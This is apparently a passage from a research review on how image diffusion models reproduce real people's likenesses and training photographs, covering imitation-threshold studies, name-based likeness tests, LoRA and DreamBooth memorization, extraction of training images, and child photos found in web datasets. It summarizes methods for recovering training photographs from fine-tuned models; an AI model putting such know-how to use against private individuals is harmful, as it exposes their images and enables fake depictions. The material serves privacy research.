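Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change an output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to that data. This is reasonable for typical faces from a large, varied set, but for a heavily copied publicity portrait it would imply that none of the copies was responsible for a nearly exact reproduction. The law professor James Grimmelmann told MIT that the work gives reason to think attribution will fail for the models that matter, so courts and technologists will need other ways to assess copying.

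## Names that bring back a real person's likeness

If a diffusion model's training set has enough captioned photographs of a person, typing their name can produce a recognizable picture of them that isn't a copy of any photograph. Deduplication does little to prevent this. The main evidence comes from one study that counted the training photographs of 800 public figures and another that compared real names with invented ones.

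### Counting one person's photographs

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated the imitation threshold, the number of training images of a person at which a model starts to produce that person's likeness. They used generators that had already been trained and compared people who had different numbers of photographs in the training data. They estimated that training many generators from scratch, each with a different number of photographs of the same person, would cost about $10 million per person. Their sample had 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. The celebrities ranged from people with no images to Donald Trump, with about 362,000.

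For each person, the team searched the training captions for the name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching pictures. About a quarter of the web links no longer worked. A face recognition model then compared the faces in each picture with up to ten reference photographs of the person from a Google search, which the team checked by hand. This check was necessary because, for Miguel Bezos, every photograph the software selected showed his son Jeff, the founder of Amazon.

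This method misses photographs whose captions don't give the name. To see how many, the team searched 100,000 random training images for ten of the most pictured celebrities. The face recognition model found them 120 times, and the caption named the person in only 6 of those cases, so the method missed 95% of the matches. The team reported a miss rate of at most 0.051% per celebrity, which makes the problem look negligible, because it divided the misses by all 100,000 images. Some of the matches were probably false, since the model identified 52 of the 120 as Abraham Lincoln.

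The threshold is therefore best read as a count of photographs captioned with the person's name. That is probably the right count for this purpose, because a photograph without the name gives the model no direct way to connect the name to the face.

Spelling causes a further undercount. The actress Thandiwe Newton had 172 images and a score of 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. When the team also searched for "Thandie Newton", they found another 12,177 images. They attribute most of the unexpectedly high scores to such aliases. The list has other cases that they don't discuss, with 360 images for "Jimmy Buffet" (the singer's surname was Buffett) and 508 for "Lew Alcindor", the name under which the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar began his career.

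### Finding the threshold

The team generated 1,000 pictures per name, using five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X" with 200 random starts each. They worded the prompts differently from the training captions to make near-copies less likely. A person's score was the average face similarity between the generated pictures and the ten training photographs most similar to them. They used only ten because a generator may learn only one version of a face. For example, Samuel L. Jackson's training photographs vary in age, hair and beard, but Stable Diffusion's pictures showed him middle-aged and bald, with little or no beard.

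People with few photographs scored close to 0, and the highest scores were about 0.5. A name that always returned a near-copy would probably score higher, so most of the generated pictures were new.

The team then sorted the people by image count and looked for the point where the scores jumped. They used a standard algorithm called PELT, which splits the sorted list into segments. In its usual form for detecting a change in the average, it minimizes

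$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{segment}}\left(s_j-\bar{s}_{\text{segment}}\right)^2+\beta\times(\text{number of splits})$$

Here $s_j$ is person $j$'s score and $\bar{s}$ is the average score in the segment. The penalty $\beta$ stops the algorithm from adding a split for every small fluctuation. The threshold is the image count at the first split.

| Generator | Images in the collection searched | Threshold, celebrities | Threshold, politicians |
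|---|---|---|---|
| LDM, a forerunner of Stable Diffusion | 400 million | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 |

These figures are less precise than they look. Each is an average over 1,000 repetitions on random subsets of the people. For celebrities on Stable Diffusion 1.1, the paper gives a margin of ±3 in one place and ±85 in another. The two are consistent if 85 is the spread of the 1,000 results and 3 is that spread divided by the square root of 1,000. More repetitions on the same people would shrink the smaller margin, so the larger one is a better guide to the uncertainty, and it puts the threshold between about 310 and 480.

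The estimated thresholds also depend on the procedure used. In 2024, Verma and colleagues reported thresholds of 364 for celebrities and 234 for politicians on both versions of Stable Diffusion 1. The final estimates for the three Stable Diffusion models are 2 to 29% higher.

Politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities on every model, probably because they appear alone in more photographs, which makes it easier to connect a name with a face. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many photographs of themselves alone as celebrities did. The television personality Cacee Cobb had 706 images, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only 6 of them, and her score was low.

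Human judgement broadly supports the threshold. Fifteen people rated how closely generated pictures of 40 celebrities resembled the real people, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the automatic scores. Half of the celebrities had image counts above the threshold, and the ratings agreed with the threshold's division 82.5% of the time. If the team counted each celebrity once, that is 33 of 40, so the threshold was wrong for 7.

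A more basic uncertainty is which images the models were trained on. The team counted photographs in the full 2.3-billion-image collection, but *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* puts Stable Diffusion 1.4's training set at 160 million images, or 7% of that. The models may therefore have needed fewer photographs than the published thresholds suggest. A random 7% of 399 photographs would be 28, but that is not a better estimate, because the selection was not random and different stages of training used different subsets. Stable Diffusion 2.1 may also have needed fewer, because its developers removed duplicates that the count may include.

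### Three assumptions and a fine-tuning check

Comparing different people can reveal a threshold only under certain assumptions. Verma and colleagues state three and test each one.

The first assumption is that people are interchangeable, so a politician with 300 photographs would get the same score as any other politician with 300. In a test of this assumption, pairs of people whose counts differed by less than 10 had an average difference in score of 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. This is weak support, because positive and negative differences cancel out in the average. In the same test on painters' styles, the average was below zero. Two people with similar counts can have very different scores, as Newton and the celebrities near her in the list did.

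The second assumption is that nothing else explains the link between image count and score. It could fail if, for example, people with more photographs also had clearer portraits or more consistent captions. To test it, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately for each of ten politicians who had become prominent after its release, such as Javier Milei. Each fine-tuning set had 10,000 images, of which 50 to 800 showed the politician, and the model trained on each set for one pass.

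| Photographs of the politician | Share of the fine-tuning set | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.16 |
| 150 | 1.5% | 0.19 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.21 |
| 250 | 2.5% | 0.26 |
| 300 | 3% | 0.27 |
| 400 | 4% | 0.29 |
| 800 | 8% | 0.34 |

The team counted a politician as imitated once the score reached 0.26, the average for politicians above the original threshold. Reaching that score took 250 photographs, compared with 234 in the estimate without fine-tuning, a difference of about 7%. They conclude that their thresholds are accurate to within 10%.

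The experiment shows that adding photographs of a person causes the likeness to appear, which comparisons between people can't establish. It is less convincing as a check on the threshold. The scores rise gradually, with no jump at 250, so the result depends on where the team set the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.21, the result would have been 200. The 234 is also a 2024 estimate, and 250 is 12 to 17% lower than the final thresholds for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, 284 and 302.

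The conditions were also very different from those of the original training. At 250 photographs, the politician made up 2.5% of the fine-tuning set, while 234 images make up about 1 in 10 million of the original collection. There is no obvious reason for the same number to apply in both cases, so the close agreement may partly be luck.

The third assumption is that every photograph of a person contributes equally. The team drew 20 random sets of 400 photographs for each of five politicians and fine-tuned on each set. Each politician's scores varied by only 0.02 to 0.03, so one random set of 400 is about as good as another. Individual photographs could still contribute unequally, because their differences mostly average out in sets that large. Verma and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that people with mostly close-up portraits scored higher than people with mostly crowded pictures.

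### 300 copies or 300 photographs

The third assumption fails for repeated photographs. If one woman's name appears with 300 copies of a single portrait and another's appears with 300 different photographs, the counting procedure would give both women a count of 300 because it doesn't remove repeats.

A simple model shows why the outcomes should differ. Treat each photograph as a combination of what the woman always looks like, $f$, and what is particular to that picture, $v_i$, such as the angle, expression and lighting. The average of $n$ different photographs is

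$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f+v_i)=f+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

If the particulars are independent and vary around zero with spread $\sigma$, the last term has a typical size of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With 300 different photographs, it is about one seventeenth of its size in a single photograph, so the model can learn the face separately from any one picture. With 300 copies of one photograph, the average is $f+v_1$, the same as for one copy. The model learns that portrait more thoroughly but gets no more information about how the woman looks from the side.

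| | 300 copies of one portrait | 300 different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | Possible, since most images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 copies, but still rare | Unlikely, since each photograph appears once |
| New likeness in another pose | Doubtful | Borderline: just above the politicians' threshold on Stable Diffusion 1.1, below the celebrities' |

Real people fall between these cases. If about a third of a celebrity's 399 images were repeats, as in the wider collection, the threshold would be roughly 270 different photographs.

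An image count also leaves out how often each photograph appears in training. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (Boogu Team, 2026) describes a test with someone who was not a celebrity. The developers added 170 everyday photographs of a colleague to a fine-tuning set of 12.6 million images, with his name in the captions. They repeated the photographs enough to make up about 1 in 1,100 of the training examples. His features became recognizable after about 5,000 showings across all the photographs, and the likeness was complete after 8,000 to 9,000, or about 50 per photograph.

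The 170 photographs are fewer than any threshold in the study of celebrities and politicians. A model may therefore learn a person's likeness from a small number of different photographs if training repeats them often enough. But this was an informal test in which the developers judged one person's likeness by eye, using a prompt that also described his hair and glasses. They did not report what the model produced from the same description with another name.

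The developers estimated that the model needed about 4,500 showings of the face with captions in the language of the prompt. They counted only half of the showings because half of the captions were in Chinese and half in English. The images with English captions may also have helped, since they showed the same face. By comparison, they found that about 300 showings were enough for the model to draw an unfamiliar Chinese character reliably.

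Verma and colleagues hope that developers will use their thresholds to avoid reproducing people. *Boogu-Image-0.1* instead used their estimates to make sure that each category in its dataset had enough examples for the model to learn.

### Real names and altered names

Counting photographs requires access to the training data, which most developers no longer publish. Alper and colleagues designed a test that requires only generating pictures with the model. They selected 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages, spread roughly evenly across levels of fame, which they measured by the logarithm of page views. The views range from about 10, for people such as the fashion executive Remo Ruffini, to almost 100,000 for the singer Shakira.

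As a control, the team also gave each person an altered name, replacing every part of the real name with the most similarly spelled alternative on Wikipedia that began with the same letter. Diana Ross became Dyana Rossi, and Greg Abel became Gren Adel. None of the altered names matched any of the roughly 190,000 people whose pages the team sampled from.

The main test is whether repeated generations show the same face. If a model has learned a person's face, different random starts should lead to pictures of that person. With an unfamiliar name, each start can lead to a different stranger. The team generated four pictures per name, converted each face into a list of numbers $e_i$ of length 1, and measured how far the lists spread around their average $\bar{e}$:

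$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar{e}\rVert^2=\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\bar{c})$$

Here $k$ is the number of pictures and $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity between pairs of them. If all four faces are identical, $\delta$ is 0. On SDXL-Base, a 2023 successor to Stable Diffusion 2, altered names had an average $\delta$ of 0.58, which corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.23. Even strangers generated from one name look somewhat alike, presumably because the name suggests a particular sex, age and ethnicity.

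A second measure compares the average face for each name with the average faces for all other names. Unfamiliar names tend to produce generic faces that closely resemble those for some other name, while a face learned by the model should be distinctive. On SDXL-Base, the two measures together explained 58% of the variation in how closely the generated faces resembled the person's real photograph.

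Neither measure can distinguish a likeness from a near-copy. A generator that returned the same portrait every time would have a very low $\delta$. Asking for the person in profile or in a different setting could help tell them apart, since a near-copy would probably keep its original pose and background.

### How well fame predicts a likeness

Fame correlates only moderately with the face similarity score (0.36 to 0.53), possibly in part because of how fame was measured. The page views come from a single day, January 1, 2026, and a news story or a holiday film could easily have changed them. All four generators also date from 2023 or 2024, so they could not have learned the face of someone who became famous in 2025. The correlation with fame at the time of training may be stronger.

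For the least famous tenth of the sample, the test could barely distinguish real names from altered ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen altered one, was between 0.41 and 0.56 across the four models. Guessing gives 0.5.

This result rules out frequent likenesses in the group but not occasional ones. Suppose a generator produced true likenesses of one in ten of these people and strangers for the rest, and the test always ranked the true likenesses first. The AUC would be

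$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.5=0.55$$

That is within the observed range. The least famous tenth has about 127 people, so some of the models could have learned about a dozen of their faces without the test detecting it.

Neither study shows whether fame has an effect of its own. Alper and colleagues did not know how many photographs of each person the models had trained on, and Verma and colleagues did not measure fame. Fame probably matters mainly because famous people appear in more captioned photographs. Researchers could test this on the first generation of Stable Diffusion by comparing people with the same number of training images but different numbers of page views.

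### SDXL and Flux

The results differ considerably between generators. SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell are sped-up versions that need fewer denoising steps.

| Generator | Parameters | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 3.5 billion | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 3.5 billion | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 12 billion | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
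| Flux1-Schnell | 12 billion | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The Flux models are more than three times as large as the SDXL models but produced fewer true likenesses, so size alone doesn't determine how many faces a generator can reproduce. Users have speculated that Flux's developers replaced the web captions or removed names from them, either of which would weaken the link between names and faces. The company has not published its training data, so outsiders can't confirm this.

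Flux still retains some link between names and faces. For the more famous half of the sample, the test could usually distinguish the faces Flux generated for real names from those it generated for altered names. However, some faces may differ from the generic ones without being good likenesses.

The same-face test is also less reliable on Flux and on the sped-up models, whose pictures vary less whatever the prompt. The spread of the four faces alone explained 55% of the variation in true likeness on SDXL-Base, but 14% on Flux1-Schnell. If someone types their own name into such a generator and sees the same face four times, that is weak evidence that the model can reproduce their likeness. Alper and colleagues advise against relying on their test alone for any single name.

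### Applying the results to private individuals

Everyone in the two main studies was a public figure or closely connected to one. The people most like private individuals were relatives of celebrities, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer (14 images) and Miguel Bezos (13). Celebrities with that few images generally scored near 0. The thresholds are untested on people with no public role, and there are reasons to think they could be too high or too low for this group.

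A model may need more photographs of a private individual than of a celebrity before it can reproduce their likeness from their name, because many of the pictures are group shots and the captions often give no surname. Shared names are another obstacle. If 50 people called David Miller each have ten captioned photographs online, the name is attached to 500 photographs of 50 different faces. If a celebrity has the same name, the prompt will most likely produce the celebrity. Alper and colleagues did not account for shared names even among public figures, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan and the computer scientist Michael Jordan.

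There are also reasons to think the number is lower. Someone with an unusual name and many clear solo portraits would give a model better material than the average celebrity does. The threshold also marks a jump in average scores, so resemblance can begin below it. In the fine-tuning experiment, 100 photographs gave a score of 0.16, and a close friend might recognize a likeness that a stranger would miss.

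Typing a person's name is unlikely to reproduce their face if they have only a few dozen captioned photographs, at least on the models Verma and colleagues tested in 2024. Most private individuals probably have no more than that, though a child whose parents run a popular family blog might. Verma and colleagues wrote that models cannot imitate people or styles with fewer than 200 training images, which is too strong for individual cases because their method estimates one threshold for a whole group.

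The evidence is also weaker for some groups than for others. Of the 1,269 people in the Wikipedia sample, 938 are White and 73 are Black. On SDXL-Base, the two measures explained 60% of the variation in likeness for White people and 39% for Black people. On Flux1-Dev, they explained 44% for men and 15% for women. The AUC on SDXL-Base, however, was highest for Black people, at 0.96, and lowest for Asian people, at 0.77. This may be because some altered names suggest a different ethnicity from the original, which would make the two sets of faces easier to tell apart.

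The number of photographs a model needs may vary by ethnicity. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that its model learned Caucasian features more readily than East Asian ones and that fine-tuning on a large Chinese dataset did not fully correct this. It attributes the difference to the dominance of Western pictures in open datasets. Neither of the two main studies reports separate thresholds by ethnicity.

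The faces a diffusion model invents are convincing and usually fit the name in the prompt. A woman who types in her own name may see a face somewhat like hers and conclude that the model trained on her photographs. She can check by generating several pictures for her name and several for a slightly altered one. If both sets resemble her equally, the model is probably relying on what the name suggests.

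Other people may not make that comparison. If someone generates a picture of a named private individual for a false news story, readers could easily accept the face as real. An invented face does not reveal what the person looks like, but the story still attaches a false picture to their name. Someone who wants a true likeness can upload a photograph of the person instead, which works even if the model has never trained on one.

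## Generators fine-tuned on a handful of personal photographs

Someone with a few photographs of a person can fine-tune an existing generator on them. The person pictured does not have to be famous or have any pictures online. Their photographs can make up the entire fine-tuning set, so near-copies are much more likely than in a generator trained only on images from the web.

### How fine-tuning adds a person to a model

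*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the most widely used methods. It trains a model on three to five photographs of one subject, all with the same caption, which combines a rare, nearly meaningless word with the type of subject, such as "a [V] dog". After about 1,000 training steps, the model connects the rare word with that dog. A user can then put the word in any prompt, and the model draws the dog in new places and poses. The team used pets and objects, but people also use the method for faces.

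Fine-tuning is meant to produce new pictures of the subject, so a near-copy of a training photograph is a failure. Ruiz and colleagues noticed that the generated pictures could repeat the views in the original photographs, especially after too much training. To prevent this, they also trained the model on pictures it had generated earlier from a general prompt such as "a dog".

DreamBooth changes most or all of the model's weights. A lighter method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each original weight matrix $W_*$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

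$$W=W_*+BA$$

If $W_*$ has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it contains about 1.6 million weights. $B$ has 1,280 rows but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 1,280 columns, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 16, the two small matrices together contain 40,960 numbers, or 2.5% as many as $W_*$. Rank 16 was the most common choice among the 63,288 shared LoRAs that Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*.

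Even a LoRA file of only a few megabytes has a lot of space for a handful of photographs. At two bytes per parameter, a 3-megabyte file holds 1.5 million parameters, or 300,000 for each of five photographs. Stable Diffusion had fewer than six parameters per training image.

### Many passes over a few photographs

A model can see a photograph often because the training set holds many copies of it or because training goes through a small set many times. The number of showings is

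$$\text{showings}=\frac{k}{N}\times T\times m$$

where $k$ is the photograph's copy count, $N$ the number of entries in the training set, $T$ the number of steps and $m$ the number of pictures per step. With five photographs and 1,000 steps of one picture each, the model sees every photograph 200 times. Each photograph also makes up a fifth of the set. To have the same share of Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images, a photograph would need 32 million copies.

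Researchers who need a model that memorizes have either duplicated some of the training images or trained for many passes over a small set. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on 200 copies each of 200 images, mixed with 120,000 images that occurred once. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 500 passes over 2,500 images.

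Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned web images and tracked how its pictures changed during training. After 16 passes through the set, the pictures were about as close to their nearest training images as the training images were to one another. After 512 passes, the average similarity had doubled and some pictures were copies. With smaller sets, memorization began after proportionally fewer steps. DreamBooth shows the model each photograph 200 times, which falls between the two checkpoints, and its set is more than a thousand times smaller.

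Training on a photograph 200 times in a small set may not have the same effect as including 200 copies of it in a large one. In DreamBooth, all the photographs share one caption, so the model does not link that caption to a single image, as it can with a publicity portrait that has its own headline. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that can already generate faces, and it usually stops early.

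### Repeated portraits and a filter for LoRAs

In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested LoRAs trained on portraits. They wanted to remove memorized images from a finished LoRA without access to its training data. Because they considered memorization relatively weak in ordinary LoRA training, they strengthened it by including 50 chosen images 50 times each.

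In one test, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on portraits from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity photographs, and compared the generated pictures with the corresponding repeated portraits. The copy-detection score averaged 0.93, so the typical output was a near-copy.

Their remedy splits each LoRA correction into simple components:

$$BA=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component responds to one pattern in a layer's input ($v_i$) and adds one pattern to the layer's output ($u_i$), with strength $\sigma_i$. The filter gives each component a score $a_i$ from 0 to 1, which is high if both patterns lie close to the main patterns in the original model's weights. The team reasons that general changes reuse these main patterns, while details of individual photographs need new ones. A hard version of the filter deletes components that score below the average for random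 patterns. A soft version multiplies each component by $a_i$, which weakens the low-scoring ones most.

The team tested the idea by splitting a LoRA into high-scoring and low-scoring components. With only the high-scoring components, the model showed no more memorization than the original model, but with only the low-scoring ones, it still reproduced the repeated images.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the soft filter reduced the average similarity from 0.93 to 0.52, and the hard filter reduced it to 0.44. On SDXL, the score fell less, from 0.84 to 0.68 with the soft filter and 0.67 with the hard filter. The team also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with portraits repeated up to 100 times, and the score after soft filtering stayed around 0.5 even at 100 repetitions.

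A score near 0.5 is hard to interpret for portraits, as in the steered searches of the CelebA models. The results are also averages, so some filtered pictures could still be near-copies. The SDXL scores make this more plausible.

Removing the repeated images before training reduced the score to 0.53 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.56 on SDXL. Most of the copying therefore came from the added repetition, and these scores don't measure what would happen with an ordinary LoRA. The experiment is closer to a case where an uploader includes the same photograph many times.

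Yu and colleagues also filtered 20 LoRAs from Civitai, a model-sharing site. For all 20, ten raters judged that the filter suppressed the copyrighted character better than four other methods did. But the team did not have the training images, so they could test only for recognizable characters and people, not whether the LoRAs contained near-copies of those images. A platform would have to filter a LoRA before releasing it, because anyone with the original file can use it unfiltered.

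### Recovering photographs from fine-tuned models

*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2024) tested models trained under more ordinary conditions. Its method compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from, steers generation towards whatever fine-tuning changed, and looks for pictures that recur. It does not need the training images.

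Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on sets of 4 to 6 photographs of an object or pet and on sets of 10 paintings by one artist, showing the model each image about 200 times. They also tested 10 models from Hugging Face whose training images were available for comparison. They counted a copy-detection score above 0.7 as a strict success and a score above 0.6 as a loose one.

| Fine-tuned models | Method | Images recovered, strict | Images recovered, loose |
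|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and pets | DreamBooth | 25% | 45% |
| Objects and pets | LoRA | 4% | 18% |
| Artists' styles | DreamBooth | 6% | 22% |
| Artists' styles | LoRA | 1% | 5% |
| Models from Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 13% | 38% |
| Models from Hugging Face | LoRA | 2% | 11% |

If the strict rates for objects also held for portraits, an outsider would recover on average 1.25 of five photographs from a DreamBooth model and about one photograph for every five LoRAs. Even the lower rate is far above the 1 in 3,300 that the 2023 search achieved with heavily duplicated web images, though the studies used different methods and definitions of a copy.

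Ordinary use is much less likely to return a training photograph. When the team entered the training caption without the usual setting that makes a model follow prompts more closely, they recovered, by the strict standard, 3% of the object photographs from the DreamBooth models and none from the LoRAs.

The targeted method also depends on the caption. On four of the artists, its loose success rate was 35% with the exact caption, 15% with a caption inferred from the model, and 0% with no caption. Keeping the caption secret gives a shared model little protection, since creators often publish the word that users need to generate the subject.

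These rates might not apply to a typical LoRA of a person, for three reasons. The team trained its own models on objects, pets and paintings, not on personal photographs. Leaving out DreamBooth's safeguard of also training on pictures the model generated probably made copying easier. The team's LoRAs had rank 64, while about 88% of the shared LoRAs with a known rank in the survey by Africa and colleagues had rank 32 or lower. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found more memorization at higher ranks, so typical LoRAs may reveal less.

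The original model may matter too. In the same survey, 69% of the LoRAs were for Flux models and only 4% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Neither Wu and colleagues' main results nor the CelebA-HQ test shows how often a Flux LoRA reproduces its training photographs.

### Patient scans

Medical generators show that a model can memorize an image that is not on the web. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on three public research collections of scans and one set of heart scans from an in-house collection. The models took no prompts, so the memorization did not depend on names.

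For each training set, the team generated an equal number of scans and used a copy-detection network to compare them with the originals. The ranges below cover two types of model.

| Scans | Number in training set | Training scans reproduced | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT, in-house | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
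| X-ray | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

The true rates are probably somewhat lower. The test wrongly flagged 5.9% of X-rays from outside the model's training data as memorized. Two radiologists examined 50 of the flagged X-ray copies, and each rejected 6. They classed most of the others as copies with small differences, such as missing blood vessels.

These models were trained from scratch, so they aren't direct evidence about fine-tuning. However, *MemControl* (2024) says that developers of medical generators usually start with a general model and fine-tune it on scans. The X-ray experiments help separate the effects of set size and repetition. After 3,000 passes, the model had memorized about 54% of a set of 5,000 X-rays but only 18% of a set of 20,000. With fewer passes over the larger set, the share fell to 6%.

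If a model copies a patient's heart scan, someone with another scan of the same patient could match the two and learn whatever else the copy reveals, though a stranger would not recognize the patient from it. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites earlier research that identified patients from their brain anatomy with 100% accuracy.

### Who could be harmed

People already share large numbers of models made to depict real individuals. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. Of these models, 80% were LoRAs. Users had downloaded the tagged models almost 15 million times, and some creators said they had used as few as 20 photographs. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt also looked more closely at about 2,000 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96% of those depicted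 women.

The "Celebrity" tag covers people few would call celebrities. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers. Hawkins and colleagues documented the trade in likenesses but generated no pictures, so they did not measure near-copies.

The harm from a near-copy depends on where the photographs came from. If someone took them from a public Instagram account, a near-copy reveals little that was not already visible, and the main danger is fake pictures of the person, including sexual ones. If they came from a family album or a former partner's phone, a near-copy could expose a photograph that had never been online, and the person in it may not know that the model exists.

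The risk of extraction arises mainly when the model's creator shares it or lets others use it. Publishing only the generated pictures still carries some risk, because one of them could be a near-copy of a training photograph. *IDDM* (2026) considers users who keep their photographs and model private but publish generated portraits, which face recognition systems may still link to those users.

A public generator trained on the web could have almost anyone's photographs in its training data, but each one is a tiny part of that data. A fine-tuned model puts far fewer people at risk, and their photographs were chosen for it. Recovery rates for fine-tuned models therefore can't be used to estimate the risk for a holiday photograph in a web dataset. The remedies also differ. A platform can delete a shared LoRA to stop new downloads, but it can't recall copies people have already saved.

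## How many copies of a private person's photograph a web dataset holds

Web datasets contain private individuals' photographs, but nobody appears to have measured how often those photographs repeat. Existing duplicate counts cover whole datasets, where private people are mixed with celebrities, products and logos. Most audits that looked for private people didn't count copies.

### Duplicates in LAION-2B

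Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, found roughly 700 million duplicates among the dataset's two billion pictures. They compressed each picture's CLIP embedding and flagged pictures whose compressed embeddings were nearly identical. When they checked 100,000 flagged pictures against the full embeddings, about 91% still counted as near-duplicates. This check mainly measures the accuracy of the compression, though they had inspected examples to set a strict threshold for near-duplicates. They expect the method missed some duplicates.

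Webster later noted that about 500 million of the pictures are identical byte for byte. If the larger count includes all of these, the other roughly 200 million duplicates differ in some way, such as size or compression.

These totals also limit how many pictures can have a high copy count. The procedure lets one picture represent each group of duplicates, so the 700 million should be the extra copies, which leaves about 1.3 billion different pictures. A picture with a copy count of $k$ uses up $k-1$ of the extras, so the number of pictures with at least $k$ copies can't exceed

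$$\frac{700\text{ million}}{k-1}$$

| Copy count | Most pictures that could have it | Share of all different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 700 million | 54% |
| 10 or more | 78 million | 6% |
| 100 or more | 7 million | 0.5% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.7 million | 0.05% |

The true numbers are probably much lower, because each row is calculated as if all the extra copies belonged to pictures with exactly the minimum count. One picture that Stable Diffusion reproduced had more than 5,000 duplicates, which account for as many extra copies as 5,000 pictures posted twice. Missed duplicates would raise the limits somewhat. On these figures, at least 46% of the different pictures occur only once.

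Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 copies among the 160 million images used for training, which were about 8% of LAION-2B. If the developers had chosen those 160 million at random, 100 copies in training would correspond to about 1,250 in LAION-2B. They did not choose at random, so this conversion is rough, but it suggests that even a photograph with 100 copies in LAION-2B may have had far fewer in training.

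### How one photograph becomes many files

A program can easily find byte-identical files by computing a short code from each file and comparing the codes. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of memorization in image classifiers, also treats re-encoded, resized and slightly cropped versions as duplicates. It describes pairs with larger differences, such as two photographs of the same painting or consecutive video frames, as harder to classify.

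Ordinary website software makes some of these copies. A blog may save an uploaded photograph as a thumbnail, a medium-sized version and the original, each with its own address. A program that collects image links could pick up all three, possibly with the same caption. A family photograph that nobody reposted might therefore appear in the dataset two or three times.

Other copies come from services that store pictures first posted elsewhere. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* examined 168 résumés in the dataset CommonPool whose owners the auditors could find online. Of these images, 54 came from a Bing image server and 53 from Pinterest, where users collect pictures. The auditors also traced an identity document to a social media account with the same name as the document's owner. CommonPool had collected the same image from another site, so deleting the original post would not have kept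 it out of the dataset.

The auditors found that 20 of the 168 résumés, or 12%, appeared on more than one image-hosting site. This figure is hard to convert into a copy count for the whole dataset. The auditors used a random sample of one entry in a thousand, which leaves out most duplicates. If the sample includes one of a picture's ten copies, the chance that it includes another is less than 1%. Repeats within the sample would therefore suggest very large copy counts, while repeats found elsewhere on the web might mean only two or three copies. Résumés also circulate as design examples, unlike private portraits.

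Directories and news syndication can produce more copies. An estate agent or dentist may use the same headshot on an employer's page, in several professional directories and in a conference programme, usually with their name beside it. A news agency's photograph can appear in dozens of newspapers with the same headline. In an example involving a celebrity, Webster and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion returned the same training picture regardless of the random seed when prompted with a German headline about Sylvester Stallone.

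Among people with no public role, those whose professional headshot appears on many web pages may be the most likely to be memorized. Their name appears with many copies of that picture and few other pictures, which seems to make a model more likely to generate near-copies. Nobody appears to have counted such headshots in a training set.

Not every web dataset removes these repeats. CommonPool's developers removed entries that had the same link and caption as another entry. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the dataset, also describes a more thorough image search that recognized compressed, recoloured and overlaid versions of a picture, but the developers used it to remove pictures that matched their test sets. If a portrait was posted at 20 addresses, all 20 copies could have stayed in the dataset.

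### Audits that found private people

Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, the larger collection that includes LAION-2B. The photographs showed births, birthday parties and school presentations, and some came from family blogs. Many had originally reached only a few people and seemed impossible to find through an online search.

A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs. One showed two boys in front of a mural, with a caption giving their full names, ages and preschool. The organization found no information about them elsewhere online. Another picture came from a YouTube video that its creator had kept out of the site's search results. By September, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), the photographs showed 362 Australian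 and 358 Brazilian children.

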